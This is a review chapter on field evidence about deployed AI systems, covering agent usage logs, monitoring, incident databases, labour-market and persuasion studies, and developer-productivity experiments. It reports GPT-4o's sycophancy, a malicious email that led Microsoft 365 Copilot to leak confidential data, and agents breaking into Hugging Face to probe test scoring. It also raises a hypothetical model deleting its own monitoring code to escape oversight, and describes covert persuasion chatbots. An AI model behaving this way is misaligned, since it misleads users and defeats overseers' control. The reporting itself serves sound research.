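Comparing field evidence with model-level metrics properly requires the same unit for both. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, came closer to this with logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They had a model read users' requests and estimate how long an experienced person would need for each. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

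These figures also have problems. People who make more requests are more likely to include a large one, so the share of users who do so would rise with heavier use even if the typical request stayed the same. To check their time estimates, Johnston and colleagues applied the same method to 1,000 competitive programming problems and found that the estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. That agreement is decent, but self-contained puzzles are a poor test of estimates for a full day's work. The logs also differ from METR's figure, which concerns what a model can finish rather than what people ask for. Even so, if a quarter of users were requesting eight-hour tasks, the gap between what models can do and what people ask of them may be smaller than Anthropic suggested.

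Turn length also doesn't measure parallel work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which is possible only because they ran several agents at once. Nearly 29% of users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at some point that week, while about two-thirds of users outside the company never ran two at once. Someone supervising five agents has less attention for each, which can't be seen from the length of individual turns.

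### Who decides, and who succeeds

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured autonomy by who made the decisions. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

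Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task at hand, from novice to expert. An accountant who had never programmed could therefore count as an expert when asking for a script to reconcile accounts. A typical prompt from a novice led the agent to take about five actions, and a typical prompt from an expert led to about 12.

The study counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and the log also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. The comparison took account of the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Occupation mattered much less, with a verified success rate in sessions that produced code of 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone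 else.

Part of the difference between novices and experts may come from how expertise and success were measured. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, so someone who asked for tests may have received a higher expertise rating, and the passing tests then counted as evidence of success. This overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because 77% of novices' sessions reached at least partial success, a looser measure that needs no firm evidence, against 91–92% for the others. A user may also have looked less expert because the session went badly, a problem that affects both measures of success.

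Anthropic could check some of Claude's labels against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But no automatic record shows a user's expertise. Anthropic also acknowledges that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

### What a provider's logs leave out

Anthropic estimated that 73% of API tool calls had a person involved, but the true figure could be higher or lower. Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound because its manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a person who was not there. However, the estimate could also miss human involvement, since a customer's staff may check an agent's work in another program, where the model's provider can't see them.

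Logs record what people typed but not what they intended. The Jellyfish data does not distinguish between a user interrupting an agent and one adding information. Claude can suggest a reason for each interruption from the surrounding text, but nobody asked the users whether those reasons were right.

Usage logs also rarely show what happens after a session. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone used the code that Claude Code wrote. Baumann and colleagues could check whether developers kept an agent's code, because their logs were linked to the code saved to each project. Developers saved only 59% of the code the agents produced. Where an agent had written virtually all the saved code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Different kinds of projects may explain some of that difference, and the scanner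 does not detect whether anyone exploited a weakness.

Sometimes a log does not show whether an action was real, because an agent that moves money in a test can produce the same tool calls as one that moves a customer's savings. Anthropic could not determine whether the cryptocurrency trades took place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The groups rated riskiest in the study may therefore be much less dangerous than their scores suggest.

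### Labels from the model, data from the company

Claude made most of the judgements in Anthropic's studies, and most of them concerned its own work. This raises the worry that Claude will be lenient with itself, but not all of its known errors are lenient. Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none, which made the agents look better supervised than they were. But in the appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic warns that the tool's summaries often assume the worst. For example, they may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask for one without allowing the answer "none".

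The appendix also says that the original accuracy tests covered only conversation topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings. The 94% result therefore does not show that labels such as "overconfident" are accurate. Anthropic recommends against using such groups to estimate how common a problem is.

Privacy protection makes these errors harder to correct, because nobody can open a conversation to check its label. Baumann and colleagues also used models to label their sessions, but they first compared the models with human experts, and other researchers can read the published logs and dispute the labels. Their sample is narrower, though, because it includes only developers willing to work in public.

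A separate problem is that the companies selling the agents also own the data. *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*, an article in The Next Web, complains that the Codex study had the company selling the product measure its success. All six authors were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Anthropic has a similar interest. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code submissions, and it used its finding about interruptions to argue that governments should not require a person to approve every action. That may be good advice, since people approve nearly everything anyway, but the logs do not show that interrupting an agent prevents as much harm as approving its actions in advance.

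Outside researchers can provide a check if a company gives them access. In 2026, Anthropic allowed teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR to investigate their own questions using samples of about 250,000 conversations each. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved work that affected other people or was hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves instead of giving it to AI. The teams were free to publish inconvenient findings, and Anthropic altered or withheld less than 5% of the categories in each study, mainly to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards.

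The teams still depended on Anthropic, which chose teams it already knew, ran every query itself and had the final say over which results to share. It removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groupings. The researchers had tested their questions on a public set of chats, but those chats were more casual than Claude's usual traffic, and some questions that worked on them failed on the real data. Anthropic's own analysts usually catch such faults by rewording a question many times over several weeks. The outside teams could not do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

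## Incident reports and monitoring after release

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a system after it goes into operation. Its sources include usage logs, automatic alarms, user complaints and accident records. Researchers who study logs often want to know how people use a system in general, whereas the other sources are mainly for detecting problems.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has surveyed the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with federal staff and about 200 outside experts. It sorts monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column of the table below are invented.

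| Category | What it measures | What a hospital could check in a medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Whether its advice gets worse after a model update |
| Operation | Whether the service stays consistent | Whether replies arrive before patients give up |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether patients understand the advice |
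| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Whether an outsider can extract patients' records |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and guidelines | Whether it keeps data longer than the rules allow |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects | Whether it sends too many people to emergency departments |

The last category is narrower than the systemic impact layer in Weidinger and colleagues' framework. Rao and colleagues cover only measurements of a system and the components it directly interacts with, so they exclude economic trends and other society-wide indicators.

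### Why people's use is hard to monitor

Human factors has the longest list of difficulties of the six categories. It also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it. That is a reasonable guess, but the comments show only what participants brought up, and the organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions.

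Monitoring is difficult partly because logs don't record what users intended or how they understood the reply. Operators often don't know whether their users are doctors, children or frail elderly people. How much a mistake matters depends on who the users are, but finding out may intrude on their privacy. Participants also asked how to detect designs that exploit users, such as a chatbot that flatters people or poses as a friend.

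People also change as they use a system. One participant called this "interpretive drift" and asked how to document it. Developers then adjust the system in response to users' feedback, so users and developers keep adapting to each other. Rao and colleagues found too little research on the result. Most users ignore pop-up surveys, and those who answer tend to be unhappy. Participants thought operators make too little use of the data their software already sends back automatically.

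NIST AI 800-4 records repeated requests from practitioners for guidance on methods, including how to run field studies, but does not supply that guidance. One participant complained that organisations can take months to approve even studies exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. If such delays are common, paperwork is part of the reason field evidence takes so long to collect.

Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easy to get. OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025.

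### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to put pleasing users ahead of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed test sets covering mathematics, coding, personality and other areas, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

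The company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were less comfortable. Some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of these vague concerns, and it chose to launch.

The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

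The problem was what OpenAI measured. The A/B test used real users, so the failure was not simply one of laboratory tests not predicting what happened in the field. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test also used those ratings, so it was likely to favour the behaviour that the new training had encouraged. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply at the time, but a person who sends an angry message on a chatbot's advice may not regret it until the next day. The rating therefore had poor construct validity as a measure of whether the model was good for its users.

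OpenAI thinks several changes contributed, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. People were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and the company had not made this a focus of its safety work.

Afterwards, OpenAI made several commitments:

- Problems with a model's behaviour or personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.
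- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who agree to give direct feedback.
- The company will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

Unease among experienced testers is a good reason to delay a launch and find out what is bothering them. OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance, so it might have been able to turn the testers' sense that the model was "slightly off" into a specific test fairly quickly. This doesn't mean OpenAI should simply have trusted its experts, because the company does not report how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that later caused no trouble. If they have doubts about most launches, their doubts about this one were weak evidence.

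### Incident databases and complaint channels

OpenAI found and described this problem itself, but researchers studying failures across many companies often turn to public incident databases. The AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), though most reports contained only basic details.

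The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news stories. It labels a story an incident if harm occurred and a hazard if harm was only plausible, and publishes an AI-generated reason for each label. The AIAAIC Repository includes controversies as well as incidents, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database that must record how each agent failed.

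How a database defines an incident affects what people can learn from it. Suppose an agent is about to pay a fraudulent invoice when an accountant stops it. The AI Incident Database could include this as a near harm, but a register limited to actual harm would leave it out. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that it is also unclear whether the same failure in a thousand separate deployments counts as one incident or a thousand.

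Complaint channels can catch problems that never reach the news. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Providers' automatic checks include fast filters that screen conversations as they happen, slower filters that re-examine anything suspicious, and periodic log reviews for patterns that both missed. More sensitive alarms also produce more false alarms, which staff have to check.

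A complaint is much more useful if the company can connect it to a log. When ChatGPT users report a problem, they can include the conversation's ID, which lets OpenAI find the full record. But many people never complain, and even specialists can be unsure where to report a problem. One participant in the NIST workshops did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

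### What investigators need from a report

A newspaper article may establish that an agent deleted a company's files without giving any clue as to why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
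- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request, excessive permissions or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking an error message. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

One incident can involve the context, the system and the model. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential information. The context included the email, and the system failed to filter it out. Public notices did not explain why the model followed the email's hidden instructions. It may have treated them as the user's, or it may have identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. Without the logs, outsiders could not tell which had happened or whether Microsoft's repair had fixed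 the cause.

Ezell and colleagues want an incident report to identify the exact version of the model and the system around it, the settings in use, and every tool the agent could access and what each allowed it to do. The report should also contain the relevant parts of the activity log, with private details removed. Developers should keep the complete log and a history of changes to the system in case investigators need to reconstruct the event.

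Those records may not exist when someone asks for them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. Such limits protect privacy, but they can make it impossible to investigate a harm noticed two months later. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or financial decisions.

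A form that demanded all of this would discourage people from filling it in. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (OECD, 2025) reduces 88 possible criteria to 29 and makes only seven mandatory. That seems a sensible compromise for a first report, since a patient or a shop assistant cannot know a model's version history, which the developer can add later.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

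The AI Incident Database gained 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months, and 148 from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). These figures count incidents by when editors added them, not when they occurred, so the last increase does not show that AI caused a third more trouble that summer. Some of the spring's additions came from a search of Balkan news for older incidents that the database had missed.

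Even a count arranged by date of occurrence would mix three things: how often a system causes harm per use, how many people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate them for one kind of harm. It estimates how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

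| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching records in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

The database records rose sixfold and almost tenfold, while the estimated number of harmful replies rose about 1.7-fold. Because use tripled, the share of conversations with a harmful reply fell by almost half. Many of the database records also did not describe separate cases. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD results, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

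The estimates are rough. They are based on the assumption that all chatbots resemble ChatGPT, and the share of bad replies comes from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues put the chance that conversations became safer as use grew at about 59%, and the chance that they became more dangerous at about 10%. In the remaining cases the trend was too weak to classify. The example still shows that a raw count can be very misleading, although a falling rate is little comfort if the total is rising, as it was here.

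Older reporting systems have the same limitation. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that NASA warns that the voluntary reports in its Aviation Safety Reporting System cannot be used to estimate how often a problem occurs. Such reports are mainly useful for learning what can go wrong.

### Investigating a single incident

An investigation examines one event closely to find out why it happened, which may determine the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. A database might record the deletion the same way whatever the model's reason. If the model was confused and trying to make the program faster, a simple rule requiring approval for deletions may be enough, but if it meant to escape monitoring, it would probably find a way around the rule.

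METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to reconstruct the behavior and reasoning of agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. Three outside researchers drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked rather than steal the answers.

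The conclusion about motive is less certain than the account of what the agents did, because it depends partly on the reasoning the agents wrote down. Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always reflect what produced an action. The researchers also had to rely on AI to read most of the material. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report.

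According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to have broader access, so that they can rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. Such an investigation could take months, so companies could do it only for the most serious incidents. They would still need a simpler log of the rest, because one investigation cannot show how widespread a problem is. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, which shows that the behaviour was not confined to one incident, but not how often it occurs.

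### Catching problems before they cause harm

Monitoring finds harm only after somebody has suffered it. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A quick response cannot undo a death, and a developer that has published a model's weights, the files anyone needs to run it, cannot take them back. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, monitoring cannot replace testing before release.

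Developers can limit how many people a fault reaches before they notice it. They can release a system to a few volunteers first, or run it silently, as Penda did when it stored AI Consult's alerts without showing them to clinicians. But a slower release works only if developers measure the right thing. OpenAI tried its update on a small group first, and the ratings supported a wider release.

Monitoring can also pick up near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and treats near-miss reporting as one of the main design choices for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss reporting system for AI, but the information may be easy to find. For example, dozens of the harmful recommendations from the first version of AI Consult never reached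 the clinicians' final notes. Penda could learn from these near misses without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

An incident that causes harm can still help prevent the next one. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests apply to later models, and the developers of the Agent Incident Registry are using its records to write test scenarios for other agents. Monitoring thus lets benchmarks cover failures that their designers had not anticipated.

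The objection is strongest for harms that never appear as incidents. Rao and colleagues cite harm that is spread across thousands of people and that nobody can observe in any one person. If a chatbot made each user slightly worse at judging medical advice, no user would have a particular event to report, and an investigator would have no single conversation to examine. Researchers could detect the change only by comparing large groups over time.

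## Evidence of effects on society

To measure AI's effects on society, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. In a drug trial, they can base this estimate on patients who did not take the drug. That is hard to do for AI's effects on society, because AI also affects people who don't use it. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot may miss out on a trainee job because a company now uses one for that work.

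The effects can also take years to appear. A firm that stops hiring trainees now may run short of experienced staff in ten years, and by then much else about the firm will have changed. The effects also come from many products at once. Rao and colleagues report that organisations may not know which AI systems their staff use, partly because staff also use personal accounts and devices.

### Designs and their assumptions

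Researchers mostly choose among four designs, each of which depends on an assumption that the data can't fully check.

| Design | What researchers compare | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Trend comparison | What happened and what the earlier trend predicted | The earlier trend would have continued |
| Difference-in-differences | Changes in groups that use AI a lot and groups that use it little | Without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount |
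| Staggered adoption | Places that already have a system and places that will get it later | The order of adoption is unrelated to where each place was heading anyway |
| Long-running experiment | People randomly assigned to different systems for weeks or months | Dropouts do not distort the comparison, and the groups do not affect each other |

Suppose a bank introduces loan software in a few branches each month, and hiring falls in every branch soon after the software arrives. A national rise in interest rates is a poor explanation, because it would have affected all the branches at the same time. Staggered adoption therefore provides more convincing evidence than a simple trend comparison. But the software would look more harmful than it is if the bank started with branches that were already shrinking, and less harmful if managers elsewhere stopped hiring because they knew it was coming.

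### The missing office jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, reported that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that the prediction comes from extending the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. This gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual number of about 31.9 million.

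White-collar employment is about 1.5 million jobs below its predicted trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 or so are jobs that the trend predicted but companies did not add. The researchers say the gap comes from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs. Employment can fall without layoffs if companies do not replace people who leave.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives earlier figures from Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, for what he calls the white-collar core of the economy. These sectors added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, and their employment peaked in November 2022. Three more years of growth at that pace would have added 1.7 million jobs. That is more than the gap in the November report,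 even without counting any jobs lost since the peak.

The two analyses may define white-collar work differently, and the choice of years also matters. A trend that starts in 2005 includes the recession of 2008–09, which lowers the average growth rate. Counting from a peak during a hiring boom makes any later shortfall look larger. The 1.5 million figure is therefore one reasonable estimate among several.

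Even a perfect baseline would not show what caused the change. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. The timing supports their caution, because employment in Levanon's figures peaked in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and companies could hardly have reorganised their offices around it within weeks. Something else probably started the decline, although AI may have prolonged it. Output in these sectors kept growing while employment fell, which would happen if AI made workers more productive, but also if companies had hired more people than they needed and were gradually reducing their staff.

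The report's data on job advertisements are more informative because they include a comparison group. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries with widespread AI use, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. Interest rates could explain this only if they affected beginners in those industries in particular. That is possible, since software companies use a lot of AI and also hired heavily during the pandemic.

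Remote work is another possible cause of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. McKinsey Quarterly cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who estimate that it accounts for much of the increase, because novices are harder to train at a distance. It also cites Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear sign of AI's effects across the whole economy but considered the growing gap between younger and older graduates consistent with an effect on early careers.

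The report's subtitle, given on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page as "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is a stronger claim than its researchers make. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject, since it exists to respond to AI's effects on jobs. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), although SAN's *Can Big Tech’s biggest AI disruptors ease the disruption?* reports that only philanthropic organisations fund its research arm. These concerns don't make the employment figures wrong. There is good evidence of a shortfall in office jobs, but only weak evidence that AI caused most of it.

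### Comparing occupations

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, used difference-in-differences to better isolate AI's effect on wages and employment. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on how people use Claude to identify those highly exposed to AI. After 2023, real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok suggest that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

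This finding and the jobs report could both be right. The finding rests on data that end earlier, and employment could fall across all office occupations without falling faster in those that use Claude most. But anyone who attributes most of the 1.5 million missing jobs to AI has to explain why the occupations that use it most did not lose more of them.

The wage result also has problems. Edlich and Slok treat AI as arriving in every occupation at the same time, so anything else that slowed pay in the same occupations after 2023 would look like an effect of AI. With adoption dates for each occupation, they could have checked whether pay slowed soon after employers adopted AI. The effect was also largest for service workers, at 24.3%, and absent among top earners, which is surprising for a technology that people use so much for office work and programming.

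### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Researchers can run randomized experiments on how chatbots affect individuals, though not on how AI affects a whole economy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the covert persuasion. The third also used this ordinary version, but had one openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

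Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's attitudes vary), or about 1 percentage point on a two-option question about the policy. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and 0.034 is close to the smallest effect that researchers could distinguish from chance with groups that size.

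The two treatments differed in other ways, so the gap does not show that persuasion stops working over time. The covert chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often. Concealment may also have weakened its arguments. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which a shopping chatbot promoted sponsored products. About 61% of participants chose one when the chatbot could persuade freely, compared with 40.7% when it was instructed to hide what it was doing. Telling participants about the promotion in advance reduced the share much less, to 55.5%.

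Some of the 21-point shift would also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. At that rate, about 8 points would remain, still far more than the covert chatbot's effect.

### From one conversation to an election

Most evidence of AI's persuasive power comes from single sessions. The strongest example is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations and found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real charity donations. Velez and colleagues do not dispute that AI can persuade, but they argue that such experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy because a chatbot cannot force anyone into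 an openly persuasive conversation.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A single-session experiment pays people to receive the message, so it measures only acceptance. To estimate an effect on society, researchers also need to know how many people would have the conversation without being paid.

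CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one firm running AI text conversations for Democratic campaigns sent more than 3 million messages before the 2026 US midterm elections. These led to about 35,000 conversations, or little more than one per 100 messages. Even on the generous assumption that every conversation was as effective as the open one in the eight-week experiment, the firm would have changed about 7,400 minds, or one for every 400 messages. Thousands of votes can still decide a close race, but this is far fewer than one would expect from the 21-point result alone.

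Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He also reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful to a campaign but does not transform politics.

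The attention argument applies to campaigns but not to a company that runs a popular chatbot, because its users are already talking to it. The covert group in the experiment is the better guide to the risk from such a company. An effect of one percentage point among 100 million voters would be a million people. The experiment covered one policy over eight weeks, so it cannot rule out a larger effect from a chatbot that raised political topics itself or kept arguing for years.

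Election results are poor evidence of whether AI persuades voters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. The midterms seem to support this. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, mostly sponsored by Republicans, yet the Democrats won easily, as many polls had predicted (CNA, *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*). But polls taken while the advertisements were running would already include any effect they had, and nobody knows what the result would have been without them. Advertisements are also very different from conversations.

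### Can anyone charge the effect to one product?

Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the others for one, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* reports that people in the 14-day group were slightly less lonely afterwards and saw more people in person. Some described asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. A regulator may want to know how much of such an effect a particular company caused, but this is difficult to determine because the experiment blocked many services together.

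The loneliness result is tentative because the estimated effect was 0.10, and the researchers had designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.3. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Even a firm result would not have isolated the effect of ChatGPT. If the researchers had blocked only ChatGPT, many participants would probably have switched to another service, and the experiment would have measured the difference between the two products.

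The same problem affects estimates of what would have happened without one company. If employers could replace its product with a rival's overnight, removing it would change almost nothing, and the same would be true of each rival. Every company could then truthfully say that its product made almost no difference, even if the products together had reduced hiring. Dividing the effect by market share doesn't solve this, because it assumes that every hour of use has the same effect, and an hour with a coding agent and an hour with a companion chatbot probably differ in their effect on loneliness. Edlich and Slok measured exposure with Claude data, but that doesn't show that Claude caused the wage result, since the occupations that use Claude heavily probably use its competitors too.

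The effects of a particular design choice are easier to establish. A company could withhold a new feature from a random group of users for six months and compare their loneliness or political views with everyone else's. OpenAI ran a similar A/B test on its sycophantic update, but this one would run longer and use a better measure than thumbs-up ratings. The experiment would not measure the company's share of a national trend, but a regulator could learn from it whether changing the feature would help, which is often more useful to know.

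### Who could collect the evidence

The necessary data are scattered. An AI provider knows how people use its product but not whether they later lose their jobs. Tax and payroll records show who has a job but not who uses AI. Employers know when they adopted a system and whom they hired afterwards. Rao and colleagues found that companies have few incentives to share such information, and that privacy law and promises to business customers may prevent them from sharing activity logs. Models that anyone can download may have no provider with logs to share.

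Governments are best placed to combine these records on employment, because they already collect payroll data and can require companies to answer questions. A statistical agency could ask employers when they began using AI and for which jobs, then compare hiring at early and late adopters. Independent researchers can learn a good deal about opinions and loneliness without help from the large AI companies. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot, and the abstention study needed only volunteers, payments and a browser extension.

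## Sampling bias in field evidence

Researchers who study AI in use rarely observe every user or system. If those they miss differ systematically from those they observe, the results will be biased, which statisticians call a selection effect. Random assignment does not prevent this, as METR found when it tried to repeat its experiment on how much AI helps software developers.

### METR's two developer experiments

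In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each of the 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed AI had saved them time, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results, in which a negative number means that AI saved time:

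| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, reports that there may have been only nine returning developers. Both of the later intervals include zero, so at face value the second experiment is weak evidence that AI helped.

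METR does not take this result at face value. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that more developers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

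Random assignment could not correct for this, because METR assigned tasks only after developers had joined the experiment and submitted them. Even a fair comparison of submitted tasks could therefore provide little evidence about the tasks developers withheld.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, although it thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more. Some developers did not finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the hardest tasks, the average time for tasks completed without AI would be too low, and AI would seem less useful than it was. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

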